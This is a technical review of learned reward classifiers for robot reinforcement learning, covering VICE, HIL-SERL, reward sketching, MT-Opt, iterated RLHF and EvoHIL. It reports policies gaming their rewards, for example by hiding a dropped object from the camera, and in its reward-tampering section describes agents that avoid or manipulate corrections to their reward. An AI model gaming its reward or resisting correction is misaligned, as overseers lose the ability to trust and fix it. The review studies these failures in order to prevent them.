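*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes policies that exploited reward models trained on simulator frames labelled with the true reward. An arm that was supposed to lift a toy banana dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. Another arm, meant to stack two cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects. In a walking task, taking the lowest prediction from several networks helped at first, but the policy soon deteriorated because it reached situations where none of the networks was reliable.

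Whether a policy finds such an error depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi review a study of language models in which training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88 per cent of the judge's false acceptances were empty answers. If the same is true of robots, one successful training run is weak evidence that a frozen classifier is safe to reuse.

### Most early rewards can be false

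A classifier can also hand out mostly false rewards before the policy has learned to exploit anything. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and the classifier accepts 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 45 of those earn a reward. Of the 950 failures, 95 earn one too. The share of false rewards is

95 / (95 + 45) = 68 per cent,

although the classifier is right about 90 per cent of all attempts. The share falls as the policy improves, and it depends heavily on how many failures the classifier accepts.

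| Attempts that succeed | False share of rewards, accepting 10% of failures | False share of rewards, accepting 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 52% |
| 5% | 68% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

These error rates are realistic. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains policies on imagined rollouts from a learned world model and rewards them with a success classifier. The classifier labelled 468 of 500 test videos from a simulator correctly. It accepted 268 of 276 successes and, by subtraction, 24 of 224 failures, or 11 per cent. Only 8 per cent of its acceptances were false, because more than half of the test videos showed successes. If a policy succeeded 5 per cent of the time and the error rates stayed the same, about 68 per cent of acceptances would again be false. Failures early in training may be easier to recognise than those in the test set, which would lower the figure.

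If the errors are random, the policy can still learn, but anyone who counts rewards as successes will calculate a success rate of 14 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. Systematic errors are more dangerous. The policy receives about twice as many rewards for failures as for successes, so it may well learn the faulty behaviour first.

False acceptances also do more harm than false rejections. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that learning got sharply worse when failures were rewarded at random, but suffered much less when successes were missed. *RoboStep* (2026) describes a system that divides a task into steps and uses a learned gate to decide when each step is complete. In simulation, success fell from 94.0 to 21.8 per cent when the gate accepted 30 per cent of incomplete steps, but only to 66.0 per cent when it rejected 30 per cent of completed ones.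 The average gap between the reward for success and the reward for failure is 0.7 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The robot can try again after a false rejection, but a false acceptance moves it on to the next step with the last one unfinished. A false acceptance does similar damage when it ends the rollout, because the robot loses the chance to finish.

### VICE uses the policy's own frames as negatives

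Fu and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier throughout learning. Their method, VICE, needs examples of success but no labelled failures. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the success examples from the policy's recorded situations and actions.
3. Update the policy with a reward computed from the new classifier.

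If the policy finds a pose that fools the classifier, frames of that pose become negatives in the next round and their score falls.

The classifier has a special form. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and p(s, a) for the quantity that the network learns. The probability that a pair comes from the success examples is then

h = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)),

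and the reward is

log h − log(1 − h) = log p(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The last term favours actions that the policy seldom chooses, which encourages exploration.

VICE did better than the classifier trained once on all three of Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks. With rewards based on success at every step, the four-legged robot ended 0.64 metres from its goal instead of 2.71. An arm that pushed a cylinder left it at a distance of 0.09 instead of 0.25, and a point in a maze ended at 0.20 instead of 0.35. On the first two tasks, VICE also beat the true yes-or-no reward, probably because its scores gave the policy some guidance before it reached the goal. But it needed 500 success states for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pushing task. It also learned only from fresh rollouts, and Singh and colleagues say it required millions of steps, too many for most real robots.

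### Asking a person about the highest-scoring frames

Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to learn from a replay buffer and reduced the number of success images to 80 per task. At fixed intervals, their program selects the frame with the highest success probability since the last query, and a person labels it as a success or failure. Selecting the frame the classifier is least certain about, which is more usual in active learning, worked less well because the aim is to find false acceptances, which occur only among frames with high scores.

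They tested the queries and VICE separately and together on the real arm, with ten trials for each entry.

| Task | Queries | Training time | VICE with queries | Queries only | VICE only | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

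The combination was clearly better than the frozen classifier, but the percentages are imprecise. A policy with a true success rate of 74 per cent would succeed in all ten trials about one time in twenty.

The replay buffer in this system stores experience without rewards. Each time the program draws old experience for training, it computes the reward with the current classifier. This rescoring, called relabelling, keeps rewards from earlier versions of the classifier out of new updates. The critic's existing estimates still reflect those earlier rewards and take time to adjust.

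### When successes count as failures

Using all of the policy's frames as negatives works as long as the policy fails at the task. Once it succeeds, images of the finished task appear in the training set as both positives and negatives. Even a success that a person has confirmed stays in the buffer and can still be used as a negative.

A simplified case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose every success example shows the same finished state, that state makes up a share q of the policy's frames, and training uses equal numbers of examples and policy frames. Ignoring actions, the best possible classifier gives the finished state a probability of

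1 / (1 + q).

Suppose a success classifier is retrained on equal numbers of goal images and frames from the policy, with the policy's frames labeled as failures. If a fraction q of those frames show the finished task, the best-fitting classifier gives a finished frame a success probability of h = 1/(1 + q). This probability is 0.99 when q is 0.01 and 0.5 when all of the policy's frames show the finished task. The reward log h − log(1 − h) for the same image falls from 4.61 to 0. If the robot were instead rewarded only when h exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.85, it would stop receiving rewards for success once q exceeded about 0.18.

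A success classifier should rank finished frames above unfinished ones, but it can instead learn to recognize the example photographs by irrelevant details such as their lighting. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how, in a related method that imitates demonstrations, the rewards for an agent's successes can then fall as low as those for its failures. A new policy trained with a classifier saved at the end of such a run could therefore fail to learn the task.

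Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's frames as unlabelled instead of negative. Let η be the share of successes among the stored frames. Let L_stored be the average penalty for calling a stored frame a failure, L_examples the same penalty for the known successes, and L_failures the penalty for true failures, which nobody has labelled. Since the stored frames are a mixture,

L_stored = η L_examples + (1 − η) L_failures,

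and therefore

(1 − η) L_failures = L_stored − η L_examples.

The program can compute every quantity on the right-hand side. If η is 0.3, the formula subtracts the penalty that 30 typical successes would add to every 100 stored frames. A real penalty cannot be negative, but a large network can push the difference below zero by memorising the examples, so Xu and Denil set a lower bound on the difference.

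The new method was compared with an older imitation method that counts all the policy's frames as negatives. On the lifting task, the older method's classifier kept accepting the expert demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those it had not seen. The new method's classifier accepted both sets throughout, and its policy came close to the expert's performance. On the harder stacking task, the new method did much better than the older one but didn't reach the best possible performance.

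The method's weak point is η, the assumed share of stored frames that show success. Low values made the classifier label everything a failure, and high values made it label everything a success. The true share also rises as the policy improves, yet Xu and Denil kept η at 0.5, which they acknowledge isn't strictly correct. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later used the same value. When only 5 per cent of the stored frames show success, a value of 0.5 subtracts ten times too much.

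Xu and Denil also used the same mathematics to train a second classifier that recognises frames resembling the labelled data, and they set the reward to zero for all other frames. In the lifting task, this removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) instead trains one network to estimate the chance of future success directly from success examples and recorded steps, in effect merging the reward classifier with the critic. More recently, Zhang and colleagues' EvoHIL treats unconfirmed frames as provisional negatives (see *A success classifier updated during training, and the rewards already stored*).

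### HIL-SERL and the return to frozen classifiers

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which takes a simpler approach. An operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button whenever the task is finished. Frames recorded during a press are positives and the rest are negatives. The usual dataset has about 200 positives and 1,000 negatives and takes around five minutes to collect. The classifier consists of a small image encoder, pretrained on general photographs, and a two-layer reward head. For some tasks, the operator adds images that the classifier might wrongly accept or reject.

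Accuracy ranged from 95 per cent for inserting a solid-state drive to 99 per cent for handing an object from one arm to another. But with the usual mix of finished and unfinished images, a classifier that always answered "unfinished" would be right 83 per cent of the time. The classifier also scores many frames per rollout. If each of 100 unfinished frames had an independent 1 per cent chance of being accepted as finished, 63 per cent of failed rollouts would earn a false reward. The actual figure is probably much lower because real errors cluster in frames that look nearly finished, but accuracy on single images isn't enough to calculate it.

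The policies nevertheless succeeded in all 100 trials of each individual task, most of them after one to two and a half hours of training. This is most likely because they seldom reached situations that differed much from the classifier's training images. Each run started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, which supplied half of every training batch, and on most tasks a person took over when the robot got into trouble. For inserting a memory module, Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions, which narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot. The same classifier might do much worse with a policy that explores freely.

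Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, used the recipe with more data, about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. They deliberately included near misses, such as a part only halfway in, seated at an angle or touching the wrong slot. They credit these images with reducing false acceptances. The classifier gives a reward of 1 only when its predicted probability of success is above 0.85, and it stays frozen while the policy learns.

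A re-run of HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 per cent of trials at inserting a peg, 88 per cent for a memory module, 99 per cent for a fixture and 85 per cent for a power connector called a busbar. With a different low-level motor controller and the same reward recipe, the rates were 100, 99, 98 and 98 per cent. The classifier therefore probably didn't cause the lower initial rates for the memory module and busbar. The memory module figures are averages over five training runs, and the others come from single runs.

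Some researchers still prefer to have a person, rather than a classifier, judge success. Luo and colleagues had someone judge each attempt at whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. *SLOPE* (2026) follows the HIL-SERL training procedure on real robots but leaves every success judgement to a human operator. That avoids retraining a classifier, but somebody has to watch the robot throughout training.

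## Reward models retrained in rounds to correct exploited errors

HIL-SERL could keep its classifier frozen because demonstrations and human help kept the robot close to familiar situations. A policy that learns from a large store of mixed experience lacks that protection. Two large projects, one at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory in London) and one at Google's own robotics group, instead retrained their reward models repeatedly, each time after labelling errors that the policy had exposed.

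### Drawing a reward curve

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, describe a robot arm that handles objects in a small basket. Recordings from every task go into one store, which held more than 400 hours of video. To define a new task, an annotator watches some of these videos and draws a curve between 0 and 1 under each one, showing how close the robot is to finishing. The curve enters a green band at the top when the task is complete. Because annotators draw while dragging through the video, each can rate hundreds of frames a minute.

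Annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better, but often used the scale differently. The network therefore learns the order of frames within a video instead of the drawn values. Write s(x) for the drawn value of frame x and r(x) for the network's score. When the sketch puts frame x_q more than 0.2 above frame x_t, the ranking loss is

max(0, r(x_t) − r(x_q) + 0.1),

which falls to zero once the network scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher. A second loss, with ten times the weight, deals with success. Frames drawn above 0.85 should score at least 0.9, and frames drawn below 0.85 should score at most 0.7.

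Two versions of the network can satisfy all these conditions and still lead to different behaviour. Suppose both give 0 to a dropped block and 0.9 to a stacked one, but a block held safely above its target scores 0.2 in one version and 0.7 in the other. Rollouts last 200 steps unless a safety stop ends them, and the robot receives the current score as its reward at every step. It can hold the block until time runs out, or try to place it once, with probability p of success. Trying is better when 0.9p exceeds the score for holding, so the robot should try if p is above 22 per cent under the first version, but only if p is above 78 per cent under the second. Retraining on the same sketches could therefore make a robot more hesitant.

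People sketched rewards for 894 rollouts for lifting a green block and 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, out of about 37,900 in the relevant dataset. Once trained, the reward model scores every frame in the store, including recordings made for other tasks, and the policy learns entirely from this stored data. A quarter of each training batch comes from the task at hand and the rest from the whole store. When Cabi and colleagues left out the other tasks' recordings, the policies failed in nearly every trial. Much of what the policy learned therefore depended on scores for footage that no person had rated.

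### Two or three rounds of repair

The first sketches for a task covered randomly chosen demonstrations, so the first reward model had seen few of the ways a robot can fail. Policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high scores for undesired behaviour. An annotator then sketched some of the rollouts that showed the delusion, and the team retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy. Each task typically took two or three of these cycles before the reward model's predictions were satisfactory. (Whether to rescore stored data after each update is a question for *A success classifier updated during training, and the rewards already stored*.)

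In the stacking task, an example from the first cycle shows the robot picking up the green block and dropping it. In the example from the second cycle it tries to stack the block, and in the third it succeeds. The final policies lifted the block in 80 per cent of trials and stacked it in 60 per cent, with ten starting positions for each figure. But the three generations of policies had trained on roughly 82, 94 and 100 per cent of the collected data, so the later ones had more data as well as a corrected reward. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

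Cabi and colleagues also tried a faster loop, in which a person corrected the reward while a policy learned from scratch to plug in a USB key. They began with 100 sketched demonstrations and added about 65 sketches during training. Average success over three runs passed 80 per cent within eight hours.

Retraining a reward model to correct an exploited error requires the robot to carry out the exploit before anyone can label it. This is fine when the robot drops a block, but much less attractive when it could break something expensive the first time.

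### One success detector for twelve tasks

Google's much larger system, described in *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), trained one policy for twelve tasks with seven robot arms, which collected nearly 800,000 rollouts over 16 months. At the end of a rollout, a single success detector received images from three cameras and output a probability of success for each task, which the system converted to a reward of 0 or 1. The policy used only one of the cameras. The detector used all three because even people often couldn't tell from a single view whether the robot had succeeded.

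Training the detector for a new task began with about 30 minutes of paired videos. In one pair, for example, a person moved a plate around, always with something on it in the first video and never in the second. The person then changed the lighting, objects and background and recorded another pair, so that the detector would not associate success with irrelevant parts of the scene. The robots still encountered scenes that the detector misjudged because of new lighting, changed surroundings or states that the policy had discovered. Staff labelled images of these scenes and retrained the detector incrementally, ending up with about 5,000 labelled images per task.

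When tasks share a success detector, errors on one task can affect another. Lifting a carrot counts as a success for "lift anything" and a failure for "lift the banana", and the system reuses each lifting rollout to train the other lifting tasks. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector on images from a robot they had excluded from the training data. On each task's own images, it accepted at most 2 per cent of failures and missed between 0 and 10 per cent of successes. But for lifting the toy milk, its false-positive rate on outcomes from other tasks was 9 per cent. Only 158 of the 6,472 test images for this task showed a success, so false successes among borrowed rollouts could easily outnumber real ones.

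These error rates describe one version of the detector. Kalashnikov and colleagues don't give error rates from before and after a retraining, or compare policies trained with different versions. Cabi and colleagues also held the reward fixed in their comparisons. Both projects ended with working robots, but we don't know how much each retraining contributed or how often it introduced a new error. Training from stored data would have made this fairly easy to measure. One could score the same rollouts with the old and new versions, train a policy on each set of scores for the same number of updates, and test both policies on the robot.

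### Repeated retraining in language models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran controlled comparisons of this kind on language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, here preferences between pairs of answers. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy then trains against it for 6,000 steps.

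The judge is a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human annotators so that the experimenters can calculate a "true" score for any policy at any time. The reward models under test have 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy has 410 million. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, varied what carried over from one round to the next, and repeated nearly every set-up eight times.

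| What carries over | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round; all rounds in full | All rounds in full did best |
| Reward models | Newest only; average score; lowest score; average of the networks' weights | Little difference with small models; average and lowest scores improved most with larger ones |
| Starting policy | Original policy; previous round's policy; a blend | Original policy was the most reliable |

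Wolf and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as their outputs diverge. After a single round, the true score became negative for policies that had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds that each began from the original policy, scores stayed positive even at that distance, however the data had been combined. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

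Keeping all the data probably helped mostly because it gave the reward model more examples to train on. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as the newest batch, and a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest batch was only slightly better than that batch alone. The old examples may also have stopped the reward model from forgetting errors it had already corrected, and either explanation gives a robotics laboratory reason to keep its old labels.

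Wolf and colleagues also rescaled each reward model's scores and the judge's scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their distributions. The difference shrank at first and then grew again as the policy moved further from the original. The comparison is useful as a warning sign, but it can't show that two rewards agree, because a reward model could swap the scores of a good answer and a bad one without changing the distribution.

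### Why some policies do not recover

Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did much worse. They exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original weights each round, with data combined in the same way, improved every time. Improving the reward model was evidently not enough to correct a policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier version.

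The paper attributes this to a loss of entropy, or variety in the policy's behaviour. The policy learns by comparing its own attempts. If long training has made the exploit almost certain, a corrected reward gives nearly all the attempts similarly low scores, and there is seldom a better one to reinforce. Suppose a robot still does the task properly once in 1,000 attempts. About 95 per cent of 50-rollout batches would then contain no proper attempt (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Blending the previous policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst-affected runs didn't recover.

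The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was also very weak in these experiments. At 0.0001 per nat, a distance of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02. A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the early exploitation and the need to recover from it.

Restarting from the original policy discards what the policy has learned since. A system like Cabi and colleagues' mainly loses computing time, and it keeps its stored attempts by people, scripts and earlier policies. A robot that learns mainly by practising would have to repeat its practice, so it may be better to save copies of the policy during training and return to one from before the exploit.

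It is also unclear whether the rounds would converge. Wolf and colleagues connect the problem to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data on which they are later tested. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it, collecting judgements of that policy's outputs, and retraining yields the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and reinforcement learning generally violates it. If two behaviours score 0.80 and 0.79, raising the second score by 0.02 can switch the policy from the first behaviour to the second. The new policy may then expose errors that the previous one never reached.

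### An adapting robot reward compared with a fixed one

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test on a real robot. The reward model is a vision-language model that estimates, from recent camera frames, the probability p that the attempt will eventually succeed. It learns from the robot's own rollouts, each labeled only with its final outcome. The reward at each step is p − 1, which is never positive and so, like the log p(s) that Singh and colleagues used, doesn't reward the robot for waiting.

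The method, called RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rewards), alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. The robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate, or place one shuttlecock onto another. Both policies had first learned from demonstrations. In round 1, the researchers trained the reward model on 50 rollouts, then used it to train the policy. In round 2, they updated the reward model with 50 rollouts from the improved policy and trained the policy again. For comparison, they trained a reward model once on all 100 rollouts and kept it fixed while they trained a policy. The amounts of data and training were the same.

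| Policy | Carrot successes in 50 trials | Shuttlecock successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32 | 30 |
| Adapting reward, after round 1 | 35 | 38 |
| Adapting reward, after round 2 | 42 | 43 |
| Fixed reward, all 100 rollouts | 36 | 39 |

Across both tasks, the adapting reward led to 85 successes in 100 trials and the fixed one to 75. If the two rewards were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Most of the difference comes from trials in which the object was farther away or in an unfamiliar position, where the adapting reward led to 12 successes in 15 trials and the fixed one to 5. Under familiar conditions, the adapting reward led to 52 successes in 55 trials and the fixed one to 50.

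The fixed reward model had also trained on the second batch of rollouts, which existed only because the adapting run had collected it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a reward model trained before the policy improved would have performed. One policy also trained in two stages and the other in one, so isolating the effect of updating the reward would require training a policy in two stages with the same reward model throughout. Wu, Wang and colleagues did not measure whether either policy exploited its reward.

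The RLER reward model estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed from a given scene, so its output should change when the policy does, unlike that of a success classifier, which depends only on the scene. Suppose the original policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time from a certain position and the improved policy 60 per cent. The correct value of p for that position rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but a model trained on equal numbers of both policies' attempts should output about 0.4. This may be one reason the pooled reward did less well. Because the correct value depends on the policy, two versions of the reward model can also give different values for the same old recording without either being wrong.

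### If an agent can foresee the update

The policies in these experiments had no evident way to anticipate a correction to their reward. A more capable agent might anticipate one and try to bring it about or avoid it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this possibility mathematically in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They use "reward function tampering" for cases where an agent changes its reward function, or prevents a change, in a way that breaks the conditions its designers relied on. Exploiting a delusion is different because the policy takes advantage of an error in the reward function but leaves the function alone.

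In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. People want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on special squares that change the reward settings directly.

Let S_t be the situation at time t and Θ_t the reward settings in force at that time. A standard agent maximises

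Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

so each situation counts according to whatever settings apply when the agent gets there. Its best plan is to change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collect both. An alternative is to evaluate the whole future with the settings in force now, at time k:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

Changing the settings no longer increases the total directly. The agent's behavior now depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it considers that new settings would change those actions, it has a reason to keep the current settings. In the example, it avoids the user and continues to gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to reverse one's plans when the objective changes. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if the current settings would govern all its later actions. It has no reason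 to avoid or seek a correction, so it walks past the user in the course of its work, is corrected, and ends up gathering diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, because its training target assumes the best next action according to current estimates. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering agents. MT-Opt uses a form of Q-learning and assigns rewards to old rollouts with the detectors available when it reloads them, which is close to evaluating everything with Θ_k. This gives some reason to expect that MT-Opt would not learn to protect its detector. But the analysis covers agents that learn while deployed, and Everitt and colleagues leave the details of learning from stored data for later work.

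Because a TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to updates, it may waste time filling the goal area with rocks, only to clear them out after the correction. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. However, its designers must specify how corrections relate to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relationship from data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent may also seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

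Another proposal has the agent optimise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the actual updates, and its designers don't need a model of the user's corrections. But the agent may ignore a real correction that would not have occurred under the safe policy. This would be a serious drawback if the correction addresses a new exploit that only the trained policy has found.

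*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a more recent approach to making an agent accept updates, gives the agent a way to reject them without penalty, then rewards it as though it had rejected them whether or not it did. The agent therefore gains nothing by resisting, and loses if resistance takes any effort. The paper notes that an agent might sometimes want an update under its original goal, for instance if the update also improved its abilities.

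Retraining an encoder can create the same incentives, because it can change what gets rewarded even if the reward head stays the same. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent might therefore try to preserve the existing encoder. The agent would have no such reason if engineers refitted the head at the same time to keep the combined reward the same.

All these guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, other agents can see the settings and use them to decide whether to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the intended task is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies cases where people's preferences change and the AI system can influence them, so the same event may earn different rewards under a person's earlier and later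 preferences. This is unlikely to matter for a task like plugging in a USB key, but it could matter for a household robot whose reward model learns from its owner's judgements, because the robot may influence those judgements as well as its own behaviour.

A perfect solution to tampering would still leave the delusions in place. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. A TI-ignoring robot would let an annotator correct its reward model, but it would exploit every error until it was corrected.

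## A success classifier updated during training, and the rewards already stored

The light in a workshop can change several times while a robot is practising. EvoHIL, which Zhang and colleagues tested under changing light, responds by retraining its success classifier while the policy is still learning. This can correct the reward, but the replay buffer then holds rewards from several versions of the classifier, and the critic learns from all of them.

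### How EvoHIL updates its classifier

An operator supervises the robot and can confirm a success at any time. EvoHIL counts a frame as a positive example only if the operator has confirmed it. Every other frame is a provisional negative, including frames the classifier has just rewarded. A success that the classifier detects wrongly therefore can't become a positive example and strengthen the same error in the classifier's next version.

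The drawback is that some real successes become negatives. If q is the probability that the operator confirms a frame that does show the finished task, then

P(confirmed | frame) = q × P(finished | frame).

The classifier learns the left-hand side. If q is the same for all frames, their order stays the same. But if the operator confirms 90 per cent of successes in good light and 50 per cent in poor light, a well-lit frame with a 60 per cent chance of being finished gets 0.54, which is higher than the 0.45 for a dim frame with a 90 per cent chance.

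A good classifier can make this problem worse. The rollout ends as soon as the classifier detects success, and if the operator has not yet confirmed it, the last frame becomes a negative. EvoHIL trains on five negatives for each positive. If all frames had equal weight and a share u of the negatives showed the finished task, the best-fitting probability for a finished frame would be 1/(1 + 5u), which falls below a threshold of 0.95 once u exceeds about 1 per cent. The classifier would then stop rewarding successes until the operator confirmed more of them, which would push the probability back up. The actual percentage will differ because EvoHIL weights its examples and penalises large departures from the original classifier's outputs.

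EvoHIL holds back a quarter of the labelled frames, and a new classifier must reach a balanced accuracy above 0.92 on them before it affects the reward. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so a classifier that labelled every frame "unfinished" would score 0.5 however rare successes were. The threshold still allows a fair number of false successes, because a classifier that labelled every positive correctly could pass while labelling nearly 16 per cent of the negatives as successes.

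After the test, the new weights replace the old ones gradually:

deployed weights ← 0.9 × deployed weights + 0.1 × new weights.

The original weights' share falls below half after seven accepted updates. This gradual change protects the critic from sudden jumps in the reward. However, the test covers only the new classifier, and the robot uses an untested blend of old and new weights. Averaging two networks' weights doesn't generally average their outputs, although the difference is probably small when the networks are similar.

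Finally, the classifier gives a reward only if its probability exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames. (An operator's confirmation earns the reward immediately.) The frozen classifier that Johannsmeier and Narang used needs only one frame above 0.85. If the classifier independently misjudged 1 per cent of the frames showing an unfinished task, requiring a second frame would cut the share of failed 100-frame attempts that earn a reward from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The real benefit is smaller because the frames are only a tenth of a second apart, and whatever causes an error in one is probably still there in the next.

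### Agreement with the operator's labels

Zhang and colleagues tracked the classifier on a low-cost robot arm that had to push a piece of candy or stow a medicine box. Each training run passed through three scenes. In the candy task, the updated classifier's agreement with the confirmation labels started near 95 per cent, fell after each change of scene, then recovered, and ended near 96 per cent. The original classifier, which was scored alongside it but never updated, ended near 46 per cent. Stowing was harder, and agreement dropped to about 65 per cent after one change of scene before it recovered.

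| Task | Final agreement, updated classifier | Final agreement, static classifier | Task success, complete system | Task success without classifier updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy pushing | about 96% | about 46% | 93% | 70% |
| Medicine-box stowing | about 91% | about 40% | 73% | 47% |

The agreement figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Each curve comes from a single training run. Each point is calculated from at most 256 frames, sampled from all the labels accumulated by then, so neighbouring points can share frames. The updated classifier may also have trained on some of the sampled frames, which would give it an advantage over the static one.

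The labels are also only a proxy for success. If the classifier correctly accepts a success that the operator didn't confirm, the comparison counts this as an error. This may partly explain why the static classifier scored below 50 per cent. The operator can confirm a success only if the deployed classifier has not already ended the rollout, so the most recognisable successes may often be labelled as negatives.

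The success rates in the table are better evidence that the updates helped, because they measure the robot's performance under a strong change of lighting. They come from 60 trials of the complete system and 30 of the version without updates. But the trials tested only one policy per version, selected from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training.

### What old rewards do to the critic

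Suppose an early version of the classifier accepts a near-miss, such as candy that stops just short of its target. The robot does this 800 times and the buffer records a reward of 1 each time. An update then corrects the error, and the next 200 near-misses earn 0. A critic that minimises its squared error learns the average,

(800 × 1 + 200 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.8.

If an honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its expected reward is 0.6, and the policy still favours the near-miss, even though a near-miss now earns nothing. The near-miss's estimated value falls below 0.6 only once fewer than 60 per cent of the stored near-misses carry the old reward. That takes another 334 failed attempts, or nearly an hour of robot time at ten seconds each.

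EvoHIL's buffer holds 200,000 steps, and the candy and stowing runs lasted 40,000 and 100,000 steps. If all three figures count robot steps, the buffer never filled up, and every false reward stayed in it until the end of the run. In a long enough run, a buffer that discards its oldest entries would eventually lose the false rewards.

The calculation assumes that the critic can't distinguish the old attempts from the new ones. If the classifier was updated because the lighting changed, the two sets of images look different, and the critic may learn a value of 1 for the near-miss under the old lighting and 0 under the new. The false value then does little harm until the old lighting returns.

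### Rewriting stored rewards or leaving them alone

The most thorough remedy is to recompute every stored reward when the reward model is updated. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does this while training simulated robots from a teacher's preferences between short clips. At regular intervals the teacher compares more clips, the reward model trains on the answers, and the program relabels the entire replay buffer with the new version. An earlier preference-based method avoided stale rewards by learning only from fresh experience, which requires many more attempts.

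Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling significantly improved performance over ten runs. They used one task and a scripted teacher. The setting also favours relabelling, because the general level of preference-based rewards can drift from one version of the reward model to the next. In addition, PEBBLE's buffer starts with experience the robot collected while it was rewarded for novelty, and that experience is useless for learning to walk until relabelling replaces its rewards.

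EvoHIL never rewrites a stored reward, which Zhang and colleagues say gives the critic a stable reward history, though they did not test rewriting them. Rewards from different versions of the classifier can therefore conflict, as they do for the 800 old near-misses and the 200 new ones. PEBBLE's stored rewards all come from the same version of its reward model, but any of them can change at the next update.

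There are still good reasons to keep some rewards unchanged. The old classifier may have classified images of the old scene correctly, and a version retrained mainly on a new scene may do worse on them. EvoHIL's classifier also treats unconfirmed successes as negatives, so a later version may reject successes that an earlier one correctly rewarded. Rewards from a person or a trusted sensor should normally stay, because rescoring would replace a measurement with an estimate.

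Engineers can often decide whether to relabel stored rewards by comparing the old and new versions of the classifier on old frames with trusted labels. If the new version is clearly better on these frames, relabelling should help. If the reward's scale or meaning has changed, they should relabel whatever the result, because the average of a success probability and a progress score measures neither the chance of success nor progress.

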